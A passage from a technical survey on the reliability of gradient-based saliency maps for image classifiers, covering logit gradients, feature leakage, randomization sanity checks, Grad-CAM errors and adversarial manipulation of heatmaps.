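|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Gradient times input | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 | 0.35 |

The black-box methods Sobol and RISE scored 0.34 and 0.41 on the same test, so filtering closed much of the gap between white-box and black-box methods. The filter added little computing time. A hundred saliency maps took 0.89 seconds with it and 0.78 without it. Filtering did not improve VarGrad, which maps how much the gradient varies between noisy copies of the input.

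Part of the gain is expected, because Muzellec and colleagues chose each cut-off to maximise the score they report, although on different images. A second measure tests how well the importance given to randomly chosen pixels matches the drop in the network's score when those pixels are removed. On this measure, plain saliency went from 0.40 to 0.39 with FORGrad. They argue that the measure favours speckled maps, and show that meaningless speckled maps score 0.31 on it while meaningless smooth ones score 0.14. The second measure is therefore weak evidence against FORGrad, but the evidence for the filter still comes mostly from one score. The benefit was also smaller for a vision transformer, a type of network without max-pooling.

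### Adding the same function to every logit

A different objection would apply even to a perfectly smooth, unsaturated network. It starts from the fact, which Lerma and Lucas also noted, that networks with identical probabilities can have very different logit maps. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, give a short proof and ask what logit gradients then describe. Take any function $g(x)$ of the image and add it to every logit, so that $\tilde{z}_k = z_k + g$. Then

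$$\tilde{p}_c = \frac{e^{z_c + g}}{\sum_k e^{z_k + g}} = \frac{e^{g}\, e^{z_c}}{e^{g} \sum_k e^{z_k}} = p_c$$

$$\nabla \tilde{z}_c = \nabla z_c + \nabla g$$

The probabilities stay the same for every image, but the logit's gradient shifts by $\nabla g$, which can be anything.

In the previous section's dog-and-cat network, the dog logit has slopes of 3 and −1 for the two pixels, and the cat logit has slopes of 1 and 1. Adding $g = -3x_1 + x_2$ to both logits changes the dog slopes to 0 and 0, and the cat slopes to −2 and 2. The saliency map for "dog" is now blank, but the network still gives this image a dog probability of 0.88 and classifies every other image as before. The altered classifier in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* likewise tended to produce the same logit heatmap for every class.

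Ordinary training doesn't rule out such a function, even if nobody adds one deliberately. The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so adding the same function to every logit doesn't change the loss.

Srinivas and Fleuret ask why logit gradients so often highlight the object if they can be arbitrary. They suggest that a logit also works as an unscaled log-probability of the image itself. If so, the gradient of the dog logit shows which changes would make the picture more typical of dog pictures, not what separates dogs from cats. The maps would then look sensible because training happens to make the distribution of pictures implied by the logits resemble the real one.

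To test this, they trained versions of an 18-layer resnet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One version had a penalty that pulled the implied distribution towards the real images, another had one that pushed it away, and a third had one on large gradients. They then replaced the pixels with the smallest gradients with the image's average colour and measured how much accuracy each network kept. The networks trained to match the real images or to have small gradients kept the most, and the one pushed away from the real images kept the least.

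In a follow-up experiment, Srinivas and Fleuret used the maps from each network to choose which pixels to replace for the ordinary network. Maps from the two better networks worked better than the ordinary network's own. This fits their hypothesis, since a map that reflects what typical pictures look like could be useful for any classifier of those pictures. It also means that a map can do well on a pixel-replacement test without coming from the network it is supposed to explain. The penalties also reduced accuracy, from 78.0% to 72.2% for the version pulled towards the real images and to 76.6% for the version with small gradients.

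Using probabilities fully answers the shared-function argument, but it doesn't make gradients reliable in general. The training loss is computed from the probability, and Srinivas and Fleuret show that adding a wave $\epsilon \sin(mx)$ to this loss changes it by at most $\epsilon$ but can change its slope at each pixel by $m\epsilon$. So two networks can have almost identical probabilities but very different probability maps.

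They also warn that noise left over from training could swamp the loss gradients, which shrink as a network becomes more confident. The shrinking alone should not change the pattern of a single map, because it scales every pixel by the same factor. For two classes, mapping the gradient of the difference between the logits avoids the shrinking, and the function shared by both logits still cancels.

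Srinivas and Fleuret recommend avoiding logit gradients where possible. But *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* found that logits gave better localization than probabilities, both for gradient methods and for those that integrate gradients. Both can be right if logits in ordinary networks contain extra information about where objects are. A logit map would then locate objects better without better explaining why the network preferred one class to another.

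### Feature leakage

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested the assumption behind saliency maps directly: do pixels with larger gradients matter more for the prediction? Their measure, DiffROAR, starts by ranking the pixels of every image by the size of their gradients. It then builds two new datasets, one that keeps only the top $k$ per cent of pixels in each image and one that keeps only the bottom $k$ per cent, with all other pixels set to zero. A new network learns from each dataset, and

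$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{accuracy with top } k\% - \text{accuracy with bottom } k\%$$

A positive value supports the assumption, and a random ranking gives zero on average.

The results varied with the data and the network. For simple networks trained on photographs of house numbers, DiffROAR was positive at every tested $k$ below 100%. For similar networks trained on small pictures of clothing, it was mostly no better than for a random ranking. For resnets trained on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, it was negative when $k$ was below about 40%, so the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful for recognising the class than those with the largest. At $k$ = 20%, three other architectures scored about −5, 2 and 1 percentage points, while versions trained to resist deliberately altered images scored about 15.

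DiffROAR relies on new networks learning the same features as the original, which nobody can verify on real photographs. Shah and colleagues therefore built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which they knew where the evidence was. Each image consists of two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, stacked in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other, the null block, always contains the same kind of square pattern, which is uninformative about the class.

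Ordinary networks classified 99.99% of these images correctly, and blacking out the null block almost never changed their answers, but their gradients highlighted both blocks. Shah and colleagues suspected that the gradient was marking places where a digit appears in other images, an effect they call feature leakage. They tested this by training networks on a version of the data in which the digit was always on top. The gradients then highlighted the digit and left the null block dark. They also ruled out leftovers from the random starting weights, because gradients before and after training were uncorrelated.

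A simplified dataset shows how leakage can arise. Each input has ten positions, with a 1 or −1 in one of the first five and zeros everywhere else, and the task is to report the sign. The sum of the first five positions is always the right answer, and its gradient is 1 at all five, even though four of them are zero in any given input. A network with a hidden layer could have a different gradient for each input, but Shah and colleagues prove that an infinitely wide one can reach an optimal solution whose gradient has the same size at all five positions and is zero at the other five. A trained network with 10,000 hidden units also weighted the five equally.

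Multiplying the gradient by the input would remove the leak in this example, because the irrelevant positions contain zeros. It does not fix the leak in BlockMNIST, where the null block contains lines. Shah and colleagues found leakage there with Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and another method that passes relevance backwards through the layers.

Occlusion, which uses no gradients, also assigned importance to the null block. This complicates the claim that the networks ignore that block. The blackout test showed that the predicted class rarely depends on the null block, but the score for that class may still change with it.

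The leaked gradient can also be read as a sign that the score would change if parts of a digit appeared in the null block, which is true of these networks. Shah and colleagues accept that this seems natural in hindsight. But they object that people use heatmaps to find out which parts of the present image led to the prediction, and would wrongly conclude that the square pattern was one of them.

Later papers have tended to treat leakage as a fault in the network. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) added a meaningless letter "A" to images of digits and then put noise on either the letter or the digit. An ordinary ResNet tolerated noise on the letter better than noise on the digit, so it did depend on the letter, but less than on the digit. *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* (2024) used BlockMNIST to measure how much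 a network relies on irrelevant features, and added a training penalty to reduce that reliance.

*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) again found substantial leakage, or highlighting in the null block, with Integrated Gradients in an accurate BlockMNIST network. Correcting the network with a single cleaned example greatly reduced the leakage and kept accuracy as high or higher. Ordinary further training on 20 cleaned examples reduced the leakage less. If changing the network can remove this highlighting, the original map probably reflected a real sensitivity, though one the network did not need to classify the images.

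## Maps that do not depend on what the network learned or can see

Some maps stay much the same when the trained network is replaced with one that has learned nothing. This fault is more basic than assigning importance to an irrelevant part of an image, since a map that does that may still reflect how the network behaves. Nobody could use a map with the more basic fault to find a mistake in a model, because a good model and a useless one would give much the same map. Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests for this fault in 2018, and researchers still disagree about how much the results mean.

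### Resetting the weights and shuffling the labels

The weight test destroys what a network has learned, starting from the top:

1. Compute a heatmap for an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, which produces the logits, with random numbers, and compute the heatmap again.
3. Reset the next layer down as well, and continue until every layer is random.
4. Measure how similar each new heatmap is to the original.

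In a variant, Adebayo and colleagues reset one layer at a time and left the others trained, to see which layers a method depends on.

The label test changes the training data instead. The experimenter shuffles the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labeled 7, and trains a new network on them. Adebayo and colleagues trained until the network gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of its training images. The network can do this only by memorizing the label of each image, and it does no better than guessing on new images. If its heatmaps match those of a network trained on the correct labels, the heatmaps cannot explain how images relate to their correct labels.

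The weight test covered Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier that Adebayo and colleagues reset in 17 steps, and small networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing). The label test used only the small networks. They compared heatmaps in four ways:

- Rank correlation of absolute values shows whether two maps put the pixels in the same order of importance.
- Rank correlation of signed values also takes account of whether each pixel's score is positive or negative.
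- SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares patterns of brightness in small windows.
- A correlation between histograms of oriented gradients compares the directions of edges.

They used the last two only for ImageNet photographs. As a check, they compared the gradient maps of 50 photographs to random noise, and all four measures were within 0.002 of zero. A clearly positive score therefore means two maps share some structure.

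### Which methods passed

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map. Adebayo and colleagues reported that these two methods gave almost the same maps no matter how many layers were reset. In the label test, guided backpropagation maps changed but still marked most of the digit in a way that might convince a person.

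In the maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird remained visible after several layers of Inception v3 were randomized, and the rank correlation with the original maps stayed high for absolute values. But the correlation for signed values dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, confirmed that a bug in the original code had kept the maps of both failing methods identical when the early layers changed. Guided backpropagation maps do depend on the early layers, but in their own runs on VGG16 the maps stayed the same after they reset the last layer. The method therefore still fails, since a method that ignores the last layer cannot fully explain a prediction.

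### How the image gets into the map

Gradient times input keeps the look of an image because the image is one of the two things it multiplies. Suppose an image has the value 1 on a digit and 0 elsewhere, and someone multiplies it by two unrelated sets of random "gradients" drawn from a normal distribution. Both products are zero everywhere outside the digit. If the digit covers a share $p$ of the image, the correlation between the absolute values of the two products is

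$$\frac{\frac{2}{\pi}(1-p)}{1-\frac{2}{\pi}p}$$

which is 0.58 for a digit that covers a fifth of the image. The correlation between the signed values is zero. The pattern is the same as in the weight test, although there is no network here at all.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, tested this explanation by leaving out the multiplication in Integrated Gradients. Without it, the SSIM between an Inception network's maps before and after randomization fell by almost half, and the maps looked random from the third reset onwards. For a language model that classified sentences as positive or negative, the explanations changed after the first reset, with or without the multiplication. The model represents each word by many numbers, and Kokhlikyan and colleagues added up the scores of those numbers,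 so positive and negative values could cancel. They advise users to compare maps with and without the multiplication.

Whether Integrated Gradients fails therefore depends on how someone reads the map. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) cites a reply by Sundararajan and Taly, who found that the method passes if the comparison keeps the signs. This is a fair defence of the signed values, but not of a heatmap that shows only absolute values.

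Guided backpropagation has no such multiplication, so its maps must get their outlines in another way. Adebayo and colleagues compared several methods with an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses neither a network nor training data. The edge detector's pictures looked strikingly like some of the heatmaps, most of all those from guided backpropagation and its variants. A viewer can easily mistake such a picture for an explanation, because people expect the evidence to be at the edges of the main object.

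Edges can appear in a saliency map without any learning. Consider a one-layer network that slides a single 3 by 3 pixel filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine filter positions covering it have an active ReLU. In an evenly coloured area, all nine are active or all nine are inactive, so every pixel has the same gradient. Near an edge, some are active and others are not, so the gradient changes there, even if the filter's weights are random.

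### Why guided backpropagation copies the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved that guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image when a simple convolutional network has random weights and enough filters. Let $y$ be a small patch of the image, $w_i$ the $i$-th filter and $V_i$ the weight that connects this filter's output to the logit. The contribution of the patch to the map is

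$$\sum_{i:\; w_i \cdot y > 0} \max(V_i, 0)\, w_i$$

The sum includes only filters that the patch switches on, so each points at least slightly in the direction of $y$. Their components in other directions are random and cancel out, so with many filters the sum is close to a multiple of $y$. Overlapping patches then rebuild the whole image. The choice of class affects only the weights $V_i$, which matters little because the method discards negative weights and the positive ones average out.

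A plain gradient uses $V_i$ itself instead of $\max(V_i, 0)$. About half of the weights are then negative, so the copies of the patch cancel. The plain gradient of a random network therefore looks like noise, while guided backpropagation gives a clean picture of the input image.

The copy is good because convolutional filters are small. Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand 3-by-3-pixel filters with three colour channels are enough to bring the error below 0.1. In a network whose hidden units are each connected to every pixel, even 70,000 units gave a worse copy than 64 convolutional filters.

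After training, the map copies only part of the image, because the network's filters respond to particular patterns, such as edges, and patches without those patterns drop out. Nie and colleagues found that a VGG16 with random weights reproduced every fine detail of a photograph of a cat, whereas the trained one left out much of the background. This difference also suggests that the bug was partly responsible for the original finding of almost no change after a full reset.

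What appears in a trained network's guided backpropagation or DeconvNet map has little to do with the class. Nie and colleagues computed maps for two randomly chosen logits, using 10,000 ImageNet photographs. The distance between the two maps was much larger for plain gradients than for guided backpropagation or DeconvNet. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that VGG16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed greatly, but the guided backpropagation map hardly changed. Finally, they loaded trained weights into only the convolutional layers and left the layers above them random. The guided backpropagation map was almost the same as for the fully trained network.

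### Why other backward rules lose the class

Sixt and colleagues found a different cause for a related family of methods. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the value of a logit and passes it backwards, dividing each unit's share among the units that feed into it. A common version counts only positive contributions, so each step multiplies a list of scores by a matrix with no negative entries. Multiplying by many such matrices in a row gives nearly the same result, apart from scale, whatever the initial scores.

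A small example shows how fast this can happen. Suppose the "dog" logit sends back the scores (1, 0) and the "cat" logit sends back (0, 1), and every layer applies the matrix

$$A = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

| Layers passed | Scores for "dog" | Scores for "cat" | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.667, 0.333 | 0.333, 0.667 | 0.8 |
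| 3 | 0.519, 0.481 | 0.481, 0.519 | 0.997 |
| 5 | 0.502, 0.498 | 0.498, 0.502 | 0.99997 |

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists differ only in scale. After five layers the two classes give practically the same map. Sixt and colleagues prove that this convergence happens under fairly general conditions, and that the limit is a rank-1 matrix, which can produce only one direction.

In tests on 200 images for each of three networks, including VGG16 and ResNet50, methods that converge gave almost identical maps for the correct class and a random one. Their SSIM was close to 1, while the other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8. On one photograph, the positive version of LRP gave nearly the same map for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel". Ordinary test images mostly show a single object, so a map that ignores the class can still mark the right object, which makes this failure easy to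 miss.

Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and black-box methods do not converge in this way. Of the methods that change the backward rule, only DeepLIFT did not converge. It compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference image and lets positive and negative contributions influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that influence, DeepLIFT converged too.

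The matrix argument does not cover guided backpropagation, whose extra ReLU makes the backward pass non-linear. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) gives a theory that covers both guided backpropagation and LRP under milder assumptions.

### Does the result depend on the task?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the usual test images could make a good method fail the sanity checks. A correct map for a network trained on MNIST should highlight the digit, but a random network may also respond to the digit because the image contains nothing else. The two maps would then look alike even if the method worked perfectly. ImageNet photographs, which often have one object in the centre, could cause the same problem.

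They therefore built tasks in which a trained network should use different image features from a random one. In one task, images contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle. They trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the added shape. In another task, each image joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the relevant object for the trained networks and gave visibly different maps for random ones.

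Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the weight test gives no reason to prefer plain gradients to guided backpropagation. Their examples show that guided backpropagation depends on training in some tasks, but this is compatible with Nie and colleagues' theory. If a network's convolutional layers learn to ignore rectangles, the rectangles drop out of the partial copy. The examples don't show that one network's maps differ between classes, which is where guided backpropagation did worst. The evidence is also mainly example pictures.

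The result of the weight test also depends on the type of network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) applied the test to three networks that find and label objects in photographs. Four methods were scored by eye on 15 images: guided backpropagation, Integrated Gradients and a SmoothGrad version of each. All four scored 7, the maximum, on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD. On Faster R-CNN, an older design, the two guided backpropagation versions scored 1 and the other two scored 5.

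Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends more on the detector than on the method, and that EfficientDet-D0 is the easiest to interpret. But they also mention a simpler reason for part of the result, which is that EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLU units, so guided backpropagation has no rule to change and computes the plain gradient.

### Noise can get the best score

Binder and colleagues accept that an explanation should change when the model's behaviour changes, but they object to ranking methods by how much it changes. SSIM between two unrelated maps is close to zero, so a method that returned fresh random noise every time would get an almost perfect score. Plain gradients of deep networks resemble noise, which gives them an advantage unrelated to faithfulness. The measure may also penalize smooth maps. Adebayo and colleagues counted Grad-CAM as a pass, although its SSIM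 results on Inception v3 were about as high as those for the two methods that failed.

The second objection is that resetting from the top leaves the lower layers trained for most of the test. If those layers do not respond to a smooth lake surface, nothing above them can, and a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after the reset. Parts of the image that strongly activate the lower layers also tend to remain important. Suppose two equally large groups of units connect to a unit above through random weights, and one group is at least ten times as active as the other. If the more active group's total contribution is positive, a theorem by Binder and colleagues implies that the other group's contribution exceeds it at most about 3% of the time.

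Skip connections preserve even more of the signal. When Binder and colleagues reset one layer near the top of ResNet-34, the new logits were still clearly correlated with the original ones, because much of the signal bypassed that layer. A faithful map should therefore stay similar too.

They also compared the weight test with an occlusion test on 1,000 ImageNet images, in which they replaced the highest-scoring regions with blurred copies and measured how far the class score fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat plain gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. This supports guided backpropagation less than it seems to, because blurring removes edges, which most classifiers need, so a map that only marks edges could do well. Srinivas and Fleuret's experiment points to the same weakness, since maps from one network worked better on a second network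 than the second network's own maps did.

Binder and colleagues recommend treating the weight test as pass or fail. They also suggest repairing it by comparing only the parts of the image to which the lower layers respond, and by excluding what passes through skip connections. Both repairs would have to be adapted to each type of network, so the test would no longer be the same for all networks.

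### What a pass is worth, and the Sobol method's own test

Passing a test shows that a map depends on the weights or the labels, but not that it depends on them in the right way. A program that used the weights to generate random speckles would pass the weight test, because new weights would produce new speckles, but its maps would explain nothing. Failing is more informative, provided that the resets changed the network's behaviour and that the task gives trained and random networks different things to respond to.

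Fel and colleagues ran the weight test on their Sobol method with Inception v3. They reset the network step by step from the logits downwards and concluded from the resulting heatmaps that the method passes. This is much weaker evidence than Adebayo and colleagues collected for gradient methods, because it comes from one network and a few images judged by eye, with no similarity scores and no label test.

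The Sobol method's design is a better reason to expect it to pass the test. The method is black-box, so the photograph can affect a heatmap only through the network's output, and the method cannot copy edges from the photograph as guided backpropagation does. Neither this argument nor the test shows whether the importance scores are correct.

### Highlighting what the network cannot use

Grad-CAM passes both tests and can still be wrong. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (2024), Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau built a network that cannot use the bottom of an image. They took a version of VGG16 whose last convolutional layer produces 14 by 14 grids, and permanently set to zero all the weights that connect the lower nine rows to the rest of the network. Positions in the upper five rows still respond to fairly large areas of the image, so the part that the network cannot use is only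 the bottom 54 of 224 rows of pixels, or 24% of the image.

After training on ImageNet, the network still had the correct class among its top five answers for 87.0% of images, compared with 90.4% without the block. A faithful map should be completely dark in the bottom 54 rows, but Grad-CAM highlighted objects there.

The cause is Grad-CAM's averaging of the slopes over each channel's grid. Suppose a channel has four positions with activations of 3 and 1 in the upper half and 2 and 4 in the lower half. The logit has a slope of 1 with respect to both upper positions and 0 with respect to both lower ones, because the network ignores them. The average slope is 0.5, and Grad-CAM multiplies every activation by it:

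| Position | Activation | Slope | Grad-CAM | Slope times activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Upper right | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Lower left | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Lower right | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The Grad-CAM map is brightest at a position that the network cannot use. HiResCAM, a variant that multiplies each activation by its own slope (last column), avoids this error.

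To measure the effect, Taimeskhanov and colleagues made two sets of images with one object in the usable part and another of the same class in the unusable part at the bottom. One set joined pairs of ImageNet photographs, and the other came from an image generator. They scored each map by calculating its size (the square root of the sum of its squared values) in the unusable part as a percentage of its size over the whole image. An evenly bright map would score 49.

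| Method | Joined photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| EigenCAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| XGradCAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| AblationCAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| ScoreCAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

All the methods in the table are relatives of Grad-CAM that combine the channels of a convolutional layer. Grad-CAM put much less of its brightness in the unusable area than an evenly bright map would, but it should have put none there. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that, for a simpler network with random weights and more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM scores are positive on average wherever the hidden part of the image is not black.

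Few real networks have a band of weights fixed at zero, so errors this clear-cut should be rare. Milder versions can occur whenever the layers above the grid treat its positions differently, as the fully connected layers of VGG16 do. ResNet50 averages each grid before computing the logits, so, as Sixt and colleagues point out, the slope is the same at every position of the last convolutional layer. Grad-CAM therefore loses no information by averaging the slopes, and its map at that layer is the same as HiResCAM's.

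## How small changes and deliberate manipulation alter the maps

A heatmap can change completely while the network's decision stays the same. Changes to the image, to the numbers that encode it, or to the network can cause this.

| What changes | What stays fixed | What can move |
|---|---|---|
| One image, by too little for a person to see | The network, its predicted class and nearly all of its confidence | The heatmap for that image |
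| The encoding of every image, with a matching correction inside the network | Every class score and every slope | Heatmaps that use the pixel values themselves |
| The network | Its decisions on ordinary images | Its slopes or its outputs on masked images, and so the heatmaps |

### Imperceptible changes to the image

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, tested 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs on SqueezeNet, a small image classifier. In their main comparison, each colour value could change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. As a control, they moved every value up or down at random. Even after this random change, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels were the same as before, whether the maps came from plain gradients, Integrated Gradients or DeepLIFT. However, 1,000 pixels are only about 2% of the image, and the overall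 shape of the maps hardly changed.

Deliberate changes distorted the maps far more. Ghorbani and colleagues altered each photograph in 300 small steps, each chosen to push the map further from the original, and kept only versions with the same predicted class. Some attacks lowered the importance of the top pixels. Others moved the map's centre of mass, and these made the most visible difference. The researchers could also move the bright area to a region they chose, such as from a trailer truck to a cloud above it. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to manipulate.

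Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and imposed a whole heatmap of their choice. Starting from an image $x$, they used gradient descent to find an altered image $x'$ that minimises

$$\|h(x') - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\, \|g(x') - g(x)\|^2$$

Here $h$ is the heatmap, $h^t$ the target heatmap and $g$ the list of the network's outputs. $\gamma$ sets how strongly the search penalises a change in the outputs. ReLU units make this search difficult because their slope is constant almost everywhere, so it provides no information about how to change the map. Both teams therefore replaced ReLU with a smooth approximation during the search, then tested the finished image on the original network.

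Dombrowski and colleagues altered 100 images for each of six methods on VGG16, aiming to give each image the heatmap of another randomly chosen image. The methods were plain gradients, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation, LRP and PatternAttribution, which weights the backward pass by patterns learned from the data. The new heatmaps closely matched their targets. In one example, a photograph of a dog received the heatmap of a cat. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the outputs was about 0.001. Plain gradients were similarly easy to manipulate on three other architectures.

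Guided backpropagation's map can be manipulated, even though it hardly changed when Nie and colleagues altered a panda photograph to change the predicted class. Their alteration targeted the class, so the map's stability in that test is little evidence that it would withstand an attack on the map itself.

Methods that don't use gradients can also be unstable. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) added random noise to handwritten digits and found that the class probability barely changed while the heatmaps varied considerably. Some of the largest changes came from occlusion and LIME, a black-box method that fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of an input.

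### Curved surfaces of equal score

All the images with the same class score as a given photograph form a surface in the space of possible images. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface. Moving along the surface leaves the score unchanged, but if the surface bends sharply, the gradient changes direction sharply too. Dombrowski and colleagues trace the success of their attack to this curvature.

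A score that depends on two pixels shows the effect:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

This equals whichever pixel is larger, so its lines of equal score have a right-angled corner where the pixels are equal. Softplus is a smooth version of ReLU that rounds off the corner:

$$\text{softplus}_\beta(t) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log\left(1 + e^{\beta t}\right)$$

A large $\beta$ keeps it close to ReLU and a small one makes it smoother.

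| Slopes for the two pixels | At (1.01, 1.00) | At (1.00, 1.01) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Softplus, $\beta = 100$ | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.27, 0.73 |
| Softplus, $\beta = 1$ | 0.502, 0.498 | 0.498, 0.502 |

With ReLU, changing each pixel by 0.01 reverses the saliency map, even though the original and changed images both score 1.01. With the smoothest version, the same change hardly affects the map.

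Dombrowski and colleagues prove a general bound for softplus networks. If $p$ and $p_0$ are two images with the same score and $h$ is the gradient rescaled to length 1, then under mild conditions

$$\|h(p) - h(p_0)\| \le \beta\, C\, d(p, p_0)$$

where $C$ depends on the network's weights and $d$ is the distance between the images along the surface. This distance can be much longer than the straight line between them, so two nearly identical images can have very different maps. A ReLU network corresponds to an infinite $\beta$, for which the bound sets no limit at all. The theorem explains how manipulation is possible, but only the experiments show that it succeeds on real photographs.

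Ghorbani and colleagues add that large images are easier to attack because many tiny changes add up. For a score of the form $g(w \cdot x)$, changing every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the worst direction shifts $w \cdot x$ by $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$, and this sum tends to grow with the number of pixels. The small images of CIFAR-10 were harder to manipulate than those of ImageNet, as this predicts. However, the formula doesn't explain how the map's pattern changes. The gradient of such a score is always a multiple of $w$, so the whole map brightens or dims together and looks the same after rescaling. The pattern can change only if the score depends on more than one combination of pixels, as in the two-pixel example.

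Smoothing works because it lowers the curvature. Dombrowski and colleagues replaced ReLU with softplus only when computing the heatmap, with $\beta$ around 1, and recovered the original maps from manipulated images for all the methods they considered. SmoothGrad had a similar effect. For a network with one layer, they prove that averaging gradients over suitable noise gives exactly the softplus gradient. Softplus needs less computation than SmoothGrad because it takes only one backward pass. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map directly, but such attacks were much less successful.

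However, the smoothed map describes a different function from the original. At the point (1.01, 1.00), the softplus version of the example with $\beta = 1$ gives a score of 1.70 instead of 1.01.

### Is the map or the network unstable?

Ghorbani and colleagues argue that their attacks expose instability in the network rather than a flaw in saliency maps. A saliency map gives the slope of the network's output at one image, and it correctly gives a different slope at the altered image.

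This defence is right about plain gradients as measurements, but people usually want to know more than the slope at a single point. In the two-pixel example, the map at (1.01, 1.00) gives all the importance to the first pixel, but setting that pixel to zero lowers the score only from 1.01 to 1.00, because the second pixel then determines the score. The map is accurate for changes of less than 0.01 and misleading for larger ones. If invisible noise can rearrange a heatmap, the heatmap's details apply to too narrow a range of images to explain what the network relies on in the photograph. The defence is also weaker for guided backpropagation, which does not compute the slope of the score.

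### A shift that the network cancels

The network cannot be at fault in a test by Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*. They add a constant $m$ to every input and correct the biases, the constant terms in the first layer, to cancel it. For a unit with weights $w$ and bias $b$, the new bias is $b - w \cdot m$, so

$$w \cdot (x + m) + (b - w \cdot m) = w \cdot x + b$$

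Every later step, output and slope then stays the same. Kindermans and colleagues argue that the heatmap should too, a requirement they call input invariance.

In the earlier dog-and-cat network, the two pixels were 2 and 1, and the dog logit was 5, with slopes of 3 and −1. If we subtract 1 from both pixels, making them 1 and 0, and adjust the biases to compensate, the logit and slopes stay the same. But gradient times input changes from 6 and −1 to 3 and 0, so the second pixel now appears irrelevant. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero changes in the same way.

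Kindermans and colleagues ran the test on a network that classifies MNIST digits with 98.3% accuracy, shifting the pixel range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0]. They also added patterned shifts, including a checkerboard. The table combines their results with algebraic predictions for plain gradients and guided backpropagation, which depend only on the weights and on which units are active.

| Method | Same shift for every pixel | Patterned shift |
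|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients, guided backpropagation | Same map | Same map |
| PatternAttribution | Same map | Same map |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | Same map | Different map |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | Different map | Different map |
| Gradient times input | Different map | Different map |
| LRP | Different map | Different map |

SmoothGrad passes or fails along with the method whose maps it averages.

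They could even choose the false explanation. Solving for the shift that makes gradient times input equal a hand-drawn cat gives, for each pixel,

$$m_i = \frac{s_i}{\partial f / \partial x_i} - x_i$$

where $s_i$ is the value of the drawing at that pixel. They limited the shift to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit stayed visible. A cat then appeared in the heatmaps from gradient times input, LRP and Integrated Gradients with either baseline. A person would notice a cat in the explanation of a digit, but Kindermans and colleagues warn that similar manipulation of audio or language data would be harder to spot.

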